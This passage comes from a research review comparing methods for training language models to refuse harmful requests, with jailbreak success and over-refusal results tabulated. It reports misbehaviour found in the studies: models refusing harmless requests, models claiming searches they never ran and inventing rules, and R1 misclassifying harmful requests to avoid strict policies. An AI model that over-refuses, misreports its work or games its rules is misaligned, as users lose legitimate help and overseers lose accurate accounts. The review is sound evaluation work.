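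| Model | Training | No attack | PAIR | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.6 | 38.4 | 16.5 |
| | Direct refusal | 0.0 | 32.0 | 8.0 |
| | Rule-based traces | 0.9 | 33.9 | 13.6 |
| | Case-based traces | 0.3 | 27.5 | 10.6 |
| Deepthought-8B | None | 7.0 | 69.3 | 40.3 |
| | Direct refusal | 0.0 | 43.1 | 5.0 |
| | Rule-based traces | 2.1 | 67.5 | 28.9 |
| | Case-based traces | 0.3 | 66.0 | 24.6 |

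Case-based traces again beat rule-based ones in every comparison. The margin is 6.4 points for Llama under PAIR but only 1.6 for Deepthought, too small a difference to be strong evidence with 313 prompts.

Training on direct refusals beat training on either kind of trace in all six comparisons except Llama under PAIR. For Deepthought, PAIR attacks succeeded 51% of the time after training on refusals and about 79% after training on either kind of trace. A student that has learned to refuse immediately has less opportunity to reason its way into accepting a cover story than one that has learned to write an analysis.

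Training on direct refusals substantially reduced helpfulness on XSTest, which Jin and colleagues attribute to the students refusing harmless requests indiscriminately. Both kinds of trace also reduced helpfulness somewhat, but the case-based ones reduced it less than the rule-based ones. After training on case-based traces, Llama answered 85.2% of XSTest's harmless requests, down from 88.0%, and Deepthought answered 86.6%, down from 88.8%.

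### How the two sets of traces differ

GPT-4o graded each rule-based trace from 1 to 5, and Jin and colleagues kept only those with a 5 for reasoning and a full refusal as the answer. To get a 5, a trace had to mention "all relevant information to the policy", including objectives, rules and style guidelines. This filter rewards thoroughness, whereas STAR-1's deducts points for unnecessary rules, which may be why the poison trace passed despite its two surplus defaults.

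GPT-4o accepted only 603 of Llama's 5,509 traces (11%), and 353 of these were about privacy. Jin and colleagues then took at most 50 from each category, which left 257 different examples, and resampled them to make a set of 500. Llama was therefore trained on many of its rule-based traces more than once, and some categories had almost no examples.

For the case-based set, the models wrote new traces for the same requests. Jin and colleagues describe no filter at this stage, and they found that some traces contained no reasoning and that others contained poor reasoning and ended in compliance. In one of their examples, the user asks where to hide a camera to spy on a roommate. In the rule-based trace, the model quotes the privacy rule, identifies the request as unauthorised surveillance and refuses, as it should in a policy-cited trace. The case-based trace contains no reasoning, only a stock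 refusal and an offer to help with something else.

For this request, the rules clearly produced the better trace. The bare refusals in the case-based training set may even have helped the students trained on it in the harm tests, since training on direct refusals also scored well. This can't be the whole explanation, because more bare refusals should also have made these students less helpful than the students trained on rules, and they were more helpful. But the refusals make it harder to credit the harm scores to the cases.

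### CADA's reward

CADA replaces fine-tuning on saved traces with reinforcement learning. The case prompt guides the model as it writes a trace and an answer to each harmful request. The score *r* is:

- −1 if the model complies
- 0 if it refuses without giving any reasoning
- 1 if it writes some reasoning and refuses

Jin and colleagues considered having a judge grade how well the trace identified the type of harm, but decided against it because traces that ended in a refusal generally gave a sensible reason. Any reasoning therefore receives the full point, even if it cites no principle or case.

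Training increases the objective

J(θ) = E[ r − r̄ − β · KL( p_θ(· | x) ‖ p_0(· | x) ) ],

where r̄ is a running average of recent scores, p_0 is the original model and β is 0.01. Subtracting the average makes the updates less noisy. If r̄ is 0.4, for example, a reasoned refusal counts as +0.6, a bare refusal as −0.4 and compliance as −1.4. The KL term penalises the model for drifting away from its original behaviour.

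Every training request is harmful, so the reward never penalises refusing a harmless one. A model that wrote a sentence of reasoning and then refused everything would earn the maximum score. Only the KL term in the objective discourages this, and it does so indirectly, because it measures drift on harmful requests.

Training is also brief, at about eight updates (one pass through 500 requests in batches of 64) compared with STAR-1's forty. This alone could have kept the models from changing much.

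The paper's main text describes the 500 requests as a random sample of harmful BeaverTails requests. According to the appendix, however, Jin and colleagues took up to 100 requests from each of their twelve categories and sampled from that pool. Rare categories such as elections should therefore make up a larger share of the sample than of BeaverTails.

### Results and ablations

Jin and colleagues compared CADA with two other ways of training on outputs from the case prompt, in place of a separate set of ablations. One is the fine-tuning already described. The other is DPO, the preference method that AIDSAFE used, with the case-based output as the chosen example and a stock refusal as the rejected one.

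They added two more sets of harmful requests, AdvBench (520) and HEx-PHI (300). The first five rows give the percentage of successful attacks, where lower is better, and the last gives the percentage of XSTest's harmless requests that the model did not refuse:

| Test | Llama: before | Fine-tuning | DPO | CADA | Deepthought: before | Fine-tuning | DPO | CADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
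| StrongREJECT, no attack | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| StrongREJECT, PAIR | 44.4 | 30.5 | 37.8 | 20.4 | 84.0 | 78.6 | 81.1 | 76.2 |
| StrongREJECT, PAP | 19.4 | 12.2 | 13.7 | 8.1 | 48.7 | 31.1 | 35.1 | 23.0 |
| AdvBench, PAIR | 48.7 | 35.6 | 43.8 | 28.0 | 92.7 | 89.1 | 90.8 | 85.1 |
| HEx-PHI, PAIR | 34.0 | 20.0 | 31.4 | 18.0 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 78.0 | 77.2 |
| XSTest, not refused | 88.0 | 85.2 | 88.8 | 89.1 | 88.8 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 91.2 |

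With Llama, CADA more than halved successful PAIR attacks on StrongREJECT without increasing over-refusal. Its gain on XSTest amounts to about three of the 250 prompts, which is too small to call an improvement. STAR-1 and AIDSAFE, however, both made their student models refuse more.

Deepthought remained very easy to jailbreak, with PAIR succeeding about three times in four. Jin and colleagues report that CADA was the safest method in every test, but their comparison leaves out direct refusal. In the earlier experiment, direct refusal had reduced Deepthought's attack success rate to 51.4% under PAIR and 6.1% under PAP, both far below CADA's rates. For Llama, CADA was clearly safer than direct refusal under PAIR and slightly safer under PAP.

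Neither model's scores changed by more than 0.3 points on tests of other abilities, namely school mathematics (GSM8K), varied reasoning tasks (BBH) and general knowledge (MMLU). However, Llama's MMLU score started at only 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so it had little room to fall.

DPO reduced over-refusal about as well as CADA but gave less protection. Jin and colleagues argue that treating stock refusals as bad examples makes a model less inclined to refuse in general. The model can also learn very little from some of the preference pairs. In the hidden camera example, the selected and rejected outputs are both bare refusals with slightly different wording.

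These comparisons show that the reinforcement learning stage adds something to fine-tuning, but not that it needs cases. Jin and colleagues never applied the same reward to a model with the detailed rules in its prompt, or to one with no policy text, and they didn't vary the KL term. They also didn't test the kind of judgment in the cybersecurity example. XSTest mostly checks whether a model can recognize a harmless request despite an alarming word, and in training the right decision was always to refuse.

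Jin and colleagues plan to release the code, data and models, but in August 2026 their repository was still a placeholder.

### The rules or the generator?

STAR-1's student models became much safer after training on traces that cite written rules. Jin and colleagues did something similar but found that rules helped less than cases and sometimes did harm, which at first seems to contradict STAR-1's result.

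One obvious difference is that R1, which wrote STAR-1's traces, is far more capable than either of the 8B models that wrote their own traces for Jin and colleagues. If a weak model misreads a long policy, its traces will be poor, and the policy may not be at fault. The filter's pass rates support this explanation. With the same policies and judge, 42% of the rule-based traces from Deepthought, the reasoning model, passed, compared with 11% of Llama's. Leaving out privacy, which supplied the most accepted traces for both models, the rates were 36% and 6%.

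However, the detailed rules also made the 70B Llama easier to jailbreak, so a bigger model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Even Deepthought, which clearly benefited from rules in its prompt, benefited slightly more from the cases.

The policies also differ in length. STAR-1's are at most about half as long as Jin and colleagues' policy on violent crime, so STAR-1 is closer to a test of short rules. Both studies could be right if short rules work and long ones don't. But more specific sub-rules helped one model in Li and colleagues' self-preservation experiments, so detail isn't always harmful.

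To separate the effect of the generator from that of the rules, researchers could have R1 and Llama 3 8B write traces for the same requests under four kinds of guidance: short principles or detailed rules, each with and without cases. The requests should include harmless ones close to the boundary. One judge would grade all eight sets using a rubric that doesn't favour citations of either kind, and each set would supply the same number of traces on the same requests. The researchers would then train a separate copy of the same student model on each set.

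If the student learned as well from R1's rule-based traces as from its case-based ones, but did not with Llama's, the problem would be the generator. If rule-based traces gave worse results with both generators, the problem would be the rules. The sets with short principles and no cases would show whether the cases helped beyond shortening the prompt. A strong generator might not settle the question in practice, since the study that compared seven generators on STAR-1's requests found that larger ones did not reliably produce safer students.

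### OpenAI's Model Spec moves toward values

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document on which Jin and colleagues had modelled their detailed rules. The new edition groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where instructions don't cover the situation.

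Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the Model Spec keeps its safety boundaries and an updated chain of command, which settles whose instructions take priority. OpenAI dropped most of the detailed guidance on style. It also said that it was exploring new training methods to teach the five core values, with results to follow, and that its models did not yet fully reflect the document.

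In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new text with the old and judges them similar in philosophy and practice. He notes that the values are still principles and rules of action, and that the absolute prohibitions are unchanged. The new edition also limits the model's use of judgment. For example, a model may point out that a user could regret an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually want as the user's decision.

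OpenAI and Jin and colleagues both doubt that a list of rules can anticipate every situation, but OpenAI wants to use the judgment of increasingly capable models, while Jin and colleagues found that small models applied long rules badly. OpenAI's reorganisation is not evidence for CADA, because the company published no comparison of rules with cases alongside it, and the category policies used to generate traces are separate internal documents that may be as detailed as before.

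Mowshowitz's main criticism applies to worked cases in general. Many of the new examples in the Model Spec have answers that several considerations support, so they don't teach a model what to do when considerations conflict. A case about helping a thief take a tourist's wallet has the same weakness. A case about the cybersecurity teacher would be more useful, because the educational purpose favours helping while the risk of reuse favours caution.

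## Replacing the policy text with a lookup tool or a short instruction

STAR-1, AIDSAFE and CADA all put written guidance about harm in the generator's prompt. Two pipelines from early 2026 leave it out of the prompt. In Adaptive Safe Context Learning (ASCL), the model uses a search tool to look up rules when a request appears to break one. ThinkSafe uses no policy, only a two-sentence instruction to refuse. If such methods work as well as traces that cite policies, there would have to be some other reason to use long policies.

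### A policy behind a search tool

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind STAR-1, argue in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* that training on traces full of rules teaches a model to associate remembered rules with refusal. Their example is a user who wants to beat his wife at checkers. A Qwen3 model trained on STAR-1 recalled the harassment policy, reasoned that the request might belittle the wife, and refused.

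ASCL keeps its 107 rules, grouped into 21 categories, in a separate document. The system prompt tells the model to try to be helpful, to search the document if it suspects a violation, and then to analyse whether the request is really harmful. The model writes a search phrase, and the tool returns the closest rules, three by default.

In one published example, a user asks for a fictional plan for getting the floor plan of a secure building without permission. The model searches for "unauthorized access to secure facilities", and the tool returns three rules with almost identical similarity scores (87.9% to 88.2%). They prohibit bypassing safety mechanisms, exploiting security vulnerabilities and leaking secrets. The model then decides to write the story without technical detail. None of the rules mentions fiction or how to respond, so the model had to work that out itself. STAR-1's policies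 are short but give more guidance than these rules.

The researchers first tried the tool on untrained Qwen3 models. It made them much safer but raised their refusal rate on harmless requests from 5–6% to 23–28%. The researchers still preferred the tool to a prompt that listed all 21 category titles or one that always included three retrieved rules. With those prompts, the models tended to match harmless requests to rules that didn't apply. But the prompts differed in tone. The one with retrieved rules told the model to reject "educational" framing, while the tool prompt asked for helpful answers, and this difference alone could have reduced refusals.

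### Writing and cleaning traces that contain a search

A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the training traces using the same tool. The harmful requests came from SALAD-Bench, sampled to cover many of the rules. The harmless ones came from OR-Bench, a collection of requests that sound harmful but aren't.

Claude Haiku 4.5 then edited the traces. Its edits included removing any reference to rules that the model had not yet retrieved. In an example from its instructions, the model begins a trace about lock maintenance by reporting that a search for "lock advice" found no relevant policies, before it has run the search. In the corrected version, the model notes that there might be a policy on lock picking and decides to check. Without this correction, the student could learn to report searches that it never ran. The untrained models already did this sometimes, and made up the rules as well.

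The editing also added reasoning. Claude was instructed to insert, at random, remarks that a request looks normal but is worth checking "for maximum rigor", and to expand the explanation of why the retrieved rules don't apply. Claude therefore wrote some of the reasons in the finished traces while editing, when it could already see how the case ended.

The final set has 980 harmful requests, all with a search, 1,469 harmless ones with a search, and 980 harmless ones that the model answers directly. Let *q* be the search, *ρ* the rules it returns, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ the reasoning before and after it. For an example with a search, fine-tuning lowers

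L(θ) = −log p_θ(c₁, q | x) − log p_θ(c₂, y | x, c₁, q, ρ).

The rules remain as context for the second half, unlike in ordinary context distillation, so the student practises using rules it can see instead of recalling them.

### Teaching the model when to search

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model makes eight attempts at each request. A safe answer to a harmful request scores 1.5 points. A safe answer to a harmless request scores 0.5, plus 1 more if the model complies. Each faulty search subtracts 0.4 points, and a response scores 0 if the model claims to have run a search that it didn't.

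The model soon came to search too often. The researchers tried deducting 0.1 for searches on harmless requests, but within 50 training steps the model had stopped searching on those requests altogether. They then tried giving more weight to whichever behaviour was rarer among the eight attempts. If *N* of the eight attempts made the same choice as a given attempt, its weight is proportional to √(8/*N*), scaled so that the weights average 1. With six attempts that search and two that don't, the weights are 0.85 and 1.46. (The method also caps extreme weights.)

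Each cell in the table gives the safety rate (higher is better), followed by the share of harmless requests refused (lower is better). Both are averages over five tests.

| Model and training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 65.7 / 6.0 | 68.9 / 5.1 | 73.8 / 5.9 |
| Untrained, brief safety reminder in prompt | 77.9 / 12.5 | 84.2 / 12.7 | 88.7 / 14.4 |
| Untrained, with tool | 92.8 / 23.4 | 96.6 / 22.7 | 97.7 / 28.4 |
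| STAR-1 | 90.2 / 22.0 | 91.2 / 18.9 | 92.6 / 18.8 |
| STAR-1 plus its harmless examples | 83.1 / 18.2 | 84.7 / 15.2 | 88.5 / 15.0 |
| ASCL after fine-tuning | 96.0 / 16.3 | 97.2 / 15.0 | 97.6 / 17.0 |
| ASCL after reinforcement learning | 98.9 / 6.0 | 99.0 / 4.3 | 98.6 / 5.8 |

The finished ASCL models are safer than the STAR-1 students and refuse far fewer harmless requests. STAR-1 with its harmless examples did no better than the reminder on the two larger models. The reminder is just an instruction to an untrained model not to answer questions that break the law or its safety policies.

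ASCL had two advantages in this comparison. Qwen3Guard, the classifier that graded the tests, also supplied the rewards during training, so the model was trained to score well with the same classifier. OR-Bench supplied both training requests and one of the over-refusal tests, and most of the late improvement came from that test, where refusals by the 4B model fell from 47% to 6%. ASCL's improvement on STAR-1 was much smaller on the other four tests, where the 4B model refused an average of 6.0% of harmless requests, compared with 8.4% for STAR-1 with harmless examples and 2.6% for the untrained model.

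Searching also seems unlikely to have caused the fall in over-refusal. The 4B model that had stopped searching on harmless requests refused 5.5% of them and had a safety rate of 98.7%, almost the same as the finished version. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without the special weights, gave an over-refusal rate of 4.4% and a safety rate of 99.1%. The weights mainly helped general reasoning, raising the average score from 76.5% to 79.1%.

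Wang, Wang and colleagues also had Claude rewrite the traces without searches, using phrases such as "According to my safety guidelines". They objected mainly that the model trained on these traces lost general reasoning ability. The case for the tool therefore rests more on preserving other abilities than on making safer decisions.

### ThinkSafe's two sentences

*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) puts a two-sentence instruction before each harmful request: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." The student writes its own trace and answer, and the researchers discard any that Llama Guard 3 classifies as unsafe. They then remove the instruction and fine-tune the student on the rest. Harmless requests go through the same process without the instruction.

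ThinkSafe's method is context distillation with a very short context. The instruction contains the verdict, so the model only has to find reasons for it, whereas STAR-1's generator has to decide whether to refuse. ThinkSafe also needs requests already labeled harmful or harmless, which it takes from SafeChain.

The paper's headline "safety average" is the mean of the harmful-response rates on three tests and the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts. The table separates the two, giving the average harmful-response rate first and the XSTest refusal rate second. Lower is better for both rates and for the safety average.

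| Student | Untrained | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 62.6 / 5.2 | 60.4 / 0.0 | 48.4 / 22.4 | 37.4 / 6.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.6 / 1.2 | 49.6 / 1.6 | 30.6 / 10.8 | 22.5 / 2.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8 / 0.8 | 41.5 / 2.0 | 24.9 / 6.8 | 5.8 / 2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 / 0.4 | 38.9 / 1.2 | 18.3 / 6.8 | 5.6 / 1.2 |
| R1-distilled 1.5B | 67.0 / 0.0 | 61.0 / 0.4 | 63.1 / 1.2 | 55.9 / 1.2 |
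| R1-distilled 7B | 57.9 / 1.2 | 50.5 / 0.4 | 49.9 / 2.4 | 39.2 / 0.4 |
| R1-distilled 8B | 52.0 / 0.4 | 44.4 / 1.6 | 14.1 / 12.0 | 24.9 / 1.6 |

Six of the seven student models gave fewer harmful responses when trained with ThinkSafe than with STAR-1, and none of the seven refused more harmless requests with ThinkSafe. The 8B distilled model was clearly safer with STAR-1, but that version refused 12% of the harmless prompts.

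However, the STAR-1 students in this table look undertrained. The 7B student gave harmful responses to 47.9% of StrongREJECT prompts, whereas STAR-1's developers reported 1.0% for the same model and dataset. It also refused only 2.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with the 36.4% that Fu and colleagues found. Both differences suggest that the training had little effect. A likely reason is that Lee and colleagues trained every model with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. LoRA may be enough with SafeChain's 40,000 prompts but not with STAR-1's 1,000 examples.

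The amount of data certainly mattered for SafePath, which trains a model only to begin its reasoning with "Let's think about safety first" and doesn't supervise the rest. With its usual 400 examples, SafePath gave Qwen3-8B a combined score of 20.7, slightly worse than no training. With ThinkSafe's prompts, SafePath scored 11.5, while ThinkSafe itself scored 4.5. The paper has no matched comparison for STAR-1, so it doesn't show that two sentences work better than a policy.

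### Removing the instruction or the reasoning

Without the refusal instruction, ThinkSafe had little effect on Qwen3-8B, whose combined score was 19.6 before training and 21.3 after. But this version also used SafeChain's stricter filter, which keeps a request only if all five sampled responses are safe. If the model handles a jailbreak safely 60% of the time, the request passes the filter with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The weak result could therefore come from losing such difficult requests, from removing the instruction, or from both.

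The researchers also deleted the reasoning from the refusals and kept it for harmless requests. The 7B distilled model's combined score worsened from 29.5 to 44.4, about its level before training, and the 8B model's worsened from 19.1 to 33.7. Qwen3-0.6B's score improved slightly, from 29.6 to 27.0. For the distilled models, safety reasoning matters even when it cites no policy. This fits the suspicion that STAR-1's students needed safe traces more than rules.

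Asking Qwen3-0.6B for more elaborate reasoning, by telling it to evaluate the risks of the request or examine its harmful intent, produced a less safe student than the plain instruction to refuse. This was the smallest model in the study, and such instructions might work better with a larger one.

### RealSafe-R1 and the price of brevity

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, had already tried a brief prompt with DeepSeek-R1 as the generator. They instructed R1 to look out for illegal or unethical risks, to refuse explicitly if the risks were very apparent, and otherwise to do what the user wants. Unlike ThinkSafe's instruction, this prompt lets the model decide whether to refuse. The researchers had tried giving R1 safety policies, but found that it sometimes avoided the stricter rules by assigning a harmful request to a more lenient category. They do not report how often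 this happened.

They collected 15,000 traces, all for harmful requests and all ending in explicit refusals. The 32B student's StrongREJECT harm score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.00 on plain requests and from 0.73 to 0.27 under PAIR, the attack used in the CADA experiments. But the students also answered fewer of XSTest's harmless prompts in full. The share fell from 94.0% to 79.2% for the 32B student and from 90.0% to 9.6% for the 7B one. The paper describes this as a slight increase in refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the 7B student's results.

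The brief prompt was probably not the main cause. Zhang, Loye and colleagues reused it to generate 1,000 safety examples and added 100 harmless questions from XSTest. Their 7B student refused only 5.3% of the remaining XSTest questions. They also varied the prompt while keeping R1 as the generator, which shows how much a few sentences can do. These are the results for the 7B student, where lower is better:

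| R1's prompt | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| (Student before training) | 63.3 | 0.8 |
| Request only | 38.0 | 2.7 |
| RealSafe-R1's prompt | 14.7 | 5.3 |
| Stricter brief prompt | 6.7 | 6.7 |

The stricter prompt tells R1 to refuse at once, without considering other ways to fulfil the request, even if the user presents it as fiction. It targets traces in which the model rejects a jailbreak's harmful request but is unsure how to treat the framing around it, such as whether to play the character the user assigned. A safety classifier passed many such traces. In a separate test, removing them along with other faulty traces cut the attack success rate from 45% to 21%, while removing only the other faulty traces made no difference.

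### What a written policy adds

*STAR-S* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison between rules and a brief prompt. The comparison is between two baselines for its main method, in which a model repeatedly improves its own traces. One baseline trains on traces written with five safety rules and five general rules about being helpful and balanced, followed by instructions almost identical to STAR-1's. The other uses RealSafe-R1's brief prompt.

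| Student | Guidance for the traces | Jailbreaks handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 14B | Ten rules | 81.1 | 11.6 |
| | Brief prompt | 84.2 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | Ten rules | 87.4 | 14.0 |
| | Brief prompt | 86.2 | 23.3 |

The rules made little difference to safety, but the students trained with them refused harmless requests about 10 points less often. This is the best evidence that written rules help a model make finer decisions. One of the safety rules includes a borderline case, in which the model should give out a public official's office phone number but not a personal one.

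The safety rules don't explain all of the advantage, though. When Wu and colleagues removed the five general rules from their main method, over-refusal rose by 4 to 5 points and safety hardly changed. A reminder to be helpful may therefore account for nearly half of the advantage, and a brief prompt could include one. The description of the RealSafe-R1 baseline is also short, so other differences between the two sets of traces may have contributed.

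Nobody has measured whether a policy makes citations easier to audit. A trace written under ThinkSafe's instruction has no rule to cite, and a STAR-1 student cites rules from memory. ASCL has an advantage because the retrieved text stays in the record, so a reviewer can compare it with what the model wrote. But its reward only penalises invented searches, not misquoted rules, and the paper doesn't report how accurately the model cites the retrieved text.

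The evidence that developers can revise the rules is also limited. With ASCL, a developer could edit the document without retraining the model, but Wang, Wang and colleagues used the same 107 rules throughout. After so much practice with one document, the model might decide as before even when a rule changes. *Beyond Static Alignment* (2026) tested a simpler kind of control. Switching a model from rejecting to guiding raised helpfulness from 0.169 to 0.259 and lowered safety from 0.984 to 0.959, but the model had trained on both modes.

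A policy can also specify what the model should do instead of complying. ThinkSafe instructs the model to refuse, and RealSafe-R1 discards every response that doesn't refuse. As with Jin and colleagues' one-sentence refusals, a student trained on data from either gets no examples of answers that offer a helpline. A developer could add a sentence about helplines to the brief instruction, but adding similar guidance for every other kind of harm would amount to writing a policy.

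## Do the traces apply the policy or only repeat it?

A citation in a trace doesn't show that the rule influenced the decision. To find out, researchers have to change the policy and see whether the decision changes too.

### Four ways to use a rule

Suppose that a privacy policy contains the earlier rule against helping anyone find a private person's home address, which also tells the model to suggest a lawful way to make contact. A user wants to send flowers to a nurse who looked after their mother, and asks for help finding the nurse's home address. The model declines and suggests sending the flowers to the hospital ward. It could have used the rule in four ways:

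| Use of the rule | What the model writes or does |
|---|---|
| Naming | It writes, "The privacy policy covers this." |
| Restating | It writes, "The privacy policy says I shouldn't help anyone find a private person's home address." |
| Applying | It writes, "The nurse is a private person, and flowers sent to the ward would arrive without a home address, so I should suggest that." |
| Depending | It declines when the rule is in its prompt, but helps with the search when the rule is missing or says the opposite. |

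A reader can confirm naming, restating and applying by comparing the trace with the policy and the request. Dependence leaves no mark in the text. Write d(π, x) for the model's decision on request *x* under policy π. The decision depends on a rule if

d(π, x) ≠ d(π′, x),

where π′ is the same policy with that rule deleted or changed. A trace records only d(π, x), so somebody has to run the model again with π′. A model that is cautious about all home addresses could write a perfect argument from the rule and still decline without it.

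That wouldn't always be a fault. A request for help threatening witnesses breaks several rules, and a model should refuse it even if one of those rules is missing. The request about the nurse is a better test because the user means well and the rule about addresses is the main reason to decline. STAR-1 contains few requests like this.

STAR-1's relevance scale, AIDSAFE's faithfulness score and OpenAI's finding that its models quoted their anti-scheming principles on new tasks all concern only what is visible in the text.

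### Counting policies in the trace

In *Compliance2LoRA*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) counted how many traces discuss a policy before and after its removal. They wanted to let a developer switch individual policies on and off without training a new model each time. A small network takes the chosen policies as input and produces extra parameters for the reasoning model. They compared this method with putting the chosen policies in the prompt and with training a separate student for each choice of policies. They used STAR-1's policies, generation prompt and larger pool of requests, as they did in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*.

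The judge, a GPT model from OpenAI, receives three policies and a trace. It returns a 1 for each policy that the trace explicitly reasons about and a 0 for each of the others. The table gives the number of traces marked 1 for the distilled 7B model, first with all the policies available and then without those on misinformation and privacy:

| Method | Misinformation (removed) | Privacy (removed) | Sexual content (kept) |
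|---|---|---|---|
| Policies in the prompt | 226 → 85 | 148 → 86 | 109, then 2% fewer |
| Separate students | 256 → 100 | 148 → 88 | 89 → 46 |
| Compliance2LoRA | 266 → 61 | 172 → 81 | 97 → 100 |

Deleting the privacy policy from the prompt reduced the number of traces that reasoned about privacy to 58% of the original count. The model could no longer read that policy, but it had learned about privacy in earlier training, and the judge can count a trace that discusses privacy in the model's own terms, as STAR-1's trace about the witnesses did. Counting these traces therefore overstates how much of the reasoning comes from the policy text.

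The separate students resemble STAR-1's students more closely, because they learn from saved traces and never see the policies. In the 7B student, leaving two policies out of the generator's prompt also halved the reasoning about sexual content, whose policy remained in the prompt. In the 1.5B student, reasoning about misinformation fell by just 8% and reasoning about privacy by 19%. The topics these students discuss in their traces correspond only loosely to the policies used to generate their training data.

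The examples in the paper show why the counts can't be used to determine whether a decision depends on a policy. When asked to arrange a meeting for sex, the model with all its policies cites the one on sexual content and refuses. With that policy and the privacy policy switched off, it goes through the others and refuses on the basis of the harassment and violence policies, even though it writes that the request isn't directly about violence. The judge's count for sexual content would fall, as intended, but the model makes the same decision and justifies it with other policies.

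In another example, a user wants intimate details of a celebrity's drug addiction. With all the policies on, the model refuses and cites the self-harm policy. With the misinformation and privacy policies off, it checks the request against the self-harm policy again, finds no conflict and answers. The decision did change here, and the privacy policy is the obvious reason, but the model hadn't cited that policy when it refused. These are single outputs, so chance could explain either case.

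The paper's safety figures suggest that the model didn't need the policies for most decisions. The untrained 7B model answered 80.0% of the test requests safely by itself and 93.6% with every policy in its prompt. If both figures cover the same requests, at least 73.6% of them got a safe answer either way. The policies may not account for all of the 13.6-point gain, because the prompt also tells the model to check its answer for compliance. The 93.6% is itself uncertain, because the paper prints the same figure for a different experiment, possibly through a copying error. Pathmanathan and Huang also report that switching off the policy on violence hardly reduced safety, which they attribute to the model's existing training to refuse violent requests.

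### Deleting the violated rule

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG* (Latent Policy Guardrails), ran the kind of test that the counts leave out. They studied guardrail models, which read a list of rules and a conversation and give a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". The cases came from DynaBench, where the list has about 14 rules on average and as many as 91. For conversations that broke a rule, the researchers deleted only that rule, which changed the correct verdict to "safe".

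When the list no longer contained the rule that the conversation had broken, Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to check content against policies that users supply, did so in only 36%.

Li, Zhao and Xiao conclude that specialised training eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies. This is reasonable to suspect, but the comparison is between models of different sizes. Plain Qwen3-4B also missed most violations to begin with. Its F1 score with the full list was 26.9%, against 55.1% with reasoning and 56.6% for DynaGuard, so its 64% probably comes from a small group of cases that were easy for it.

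The researchers also deleted the entire list of rules. All three models then labeled nearly everything safe, and their F1 scores fell below 6%. DynaGuard can't have been relying on the content of the conversations alone, or it would have kept labeling the same ones unsafe. Perhaps any list of rules in its prompt was enough to bias it toward finding violations. If so, a trace generator might become more cautious whenever its prompt includes a policy, regardless of the policy's content.

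Some verdicts may also change for reasons unrelated to the missing rule. On another benchmark, the researchers changed only the order of the rules, which should make no difference. Qwen3-4B's verdicts were consistent 79.6% of the time without reasoning and 89.1% with it, and DynaGuard's were consistent 86.7% of the time. A deletion test therefore needs a control that deletes an irrelevant rule.

The same method can be used on trace generators, which also have the rules in their prompts, but the percentages don't apply to them. R1's decisions should change less often, because R1 would flag most of STAR-1's requests without any policy, whereas the guardrail models rarely flagged DynaBench's conversations unless they had rules to check them against. A more encouraging result for trace pipelines is that Qwen3-4B's decisions reflected the deletion more often when it wrote out its reasoning first.

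### Judging one image under two policies

A model that is biased towards "safe" verdicts can look good in a deletion test. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by requiring both verdicts on the same material. For example, a medical policy might allow a picture of a naked body in an educational context, while a family policy blocks it. The benchmark has 265 images and 28 policies, and each prompt combines seven policies, one per risk category.

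The researchers group the prompts by image and category, then form every pair whose correct verdicts differ. A model gets credit for a pair only if both verdicts are right. The policy shift score is the average share of correct pairs. A model that ignores the policy gives the same verdict both times and scores 0. A model that chose each verdict by coin toss would get both right a quarter of the time.

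Ordinary scores can hide this failure. If half the cases are violations and a model calls everything unsafe, its precision is 50% and its recall 100%, which gives an F1 of 67%. These are averages over the benchmark's two halves:

| Model | F1 | Policy shift score |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised guardrail | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 48.1 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, with reasoning | 52.4 | 29.8 |
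| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner has a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4, but it almost never judges both halves of a pair correctly. Its score on pairs is far below random guessing, so it must usually give the same verdict under both policies. Like DynaGuard, it is a specialised safety model that has evidently learned what violations tend to look like. A student that learned to refuse based on the same patterns would do well on StrongREJECT.

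Song and colleagues trained their own model partly on matched pairs, in which one policy blocks an image and another allows it. An extra loss pushed the score for "unsafe" higher under the blocking policy than under the other. When they removed that loss but kept the pairs, the 7B model's F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2. STAR-1 has no such pairs. Each request comes with only one decision, so training does not penalize a student model whose decision doesn't depend on the rule it has just cited.

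### When the trace and the answer disagree

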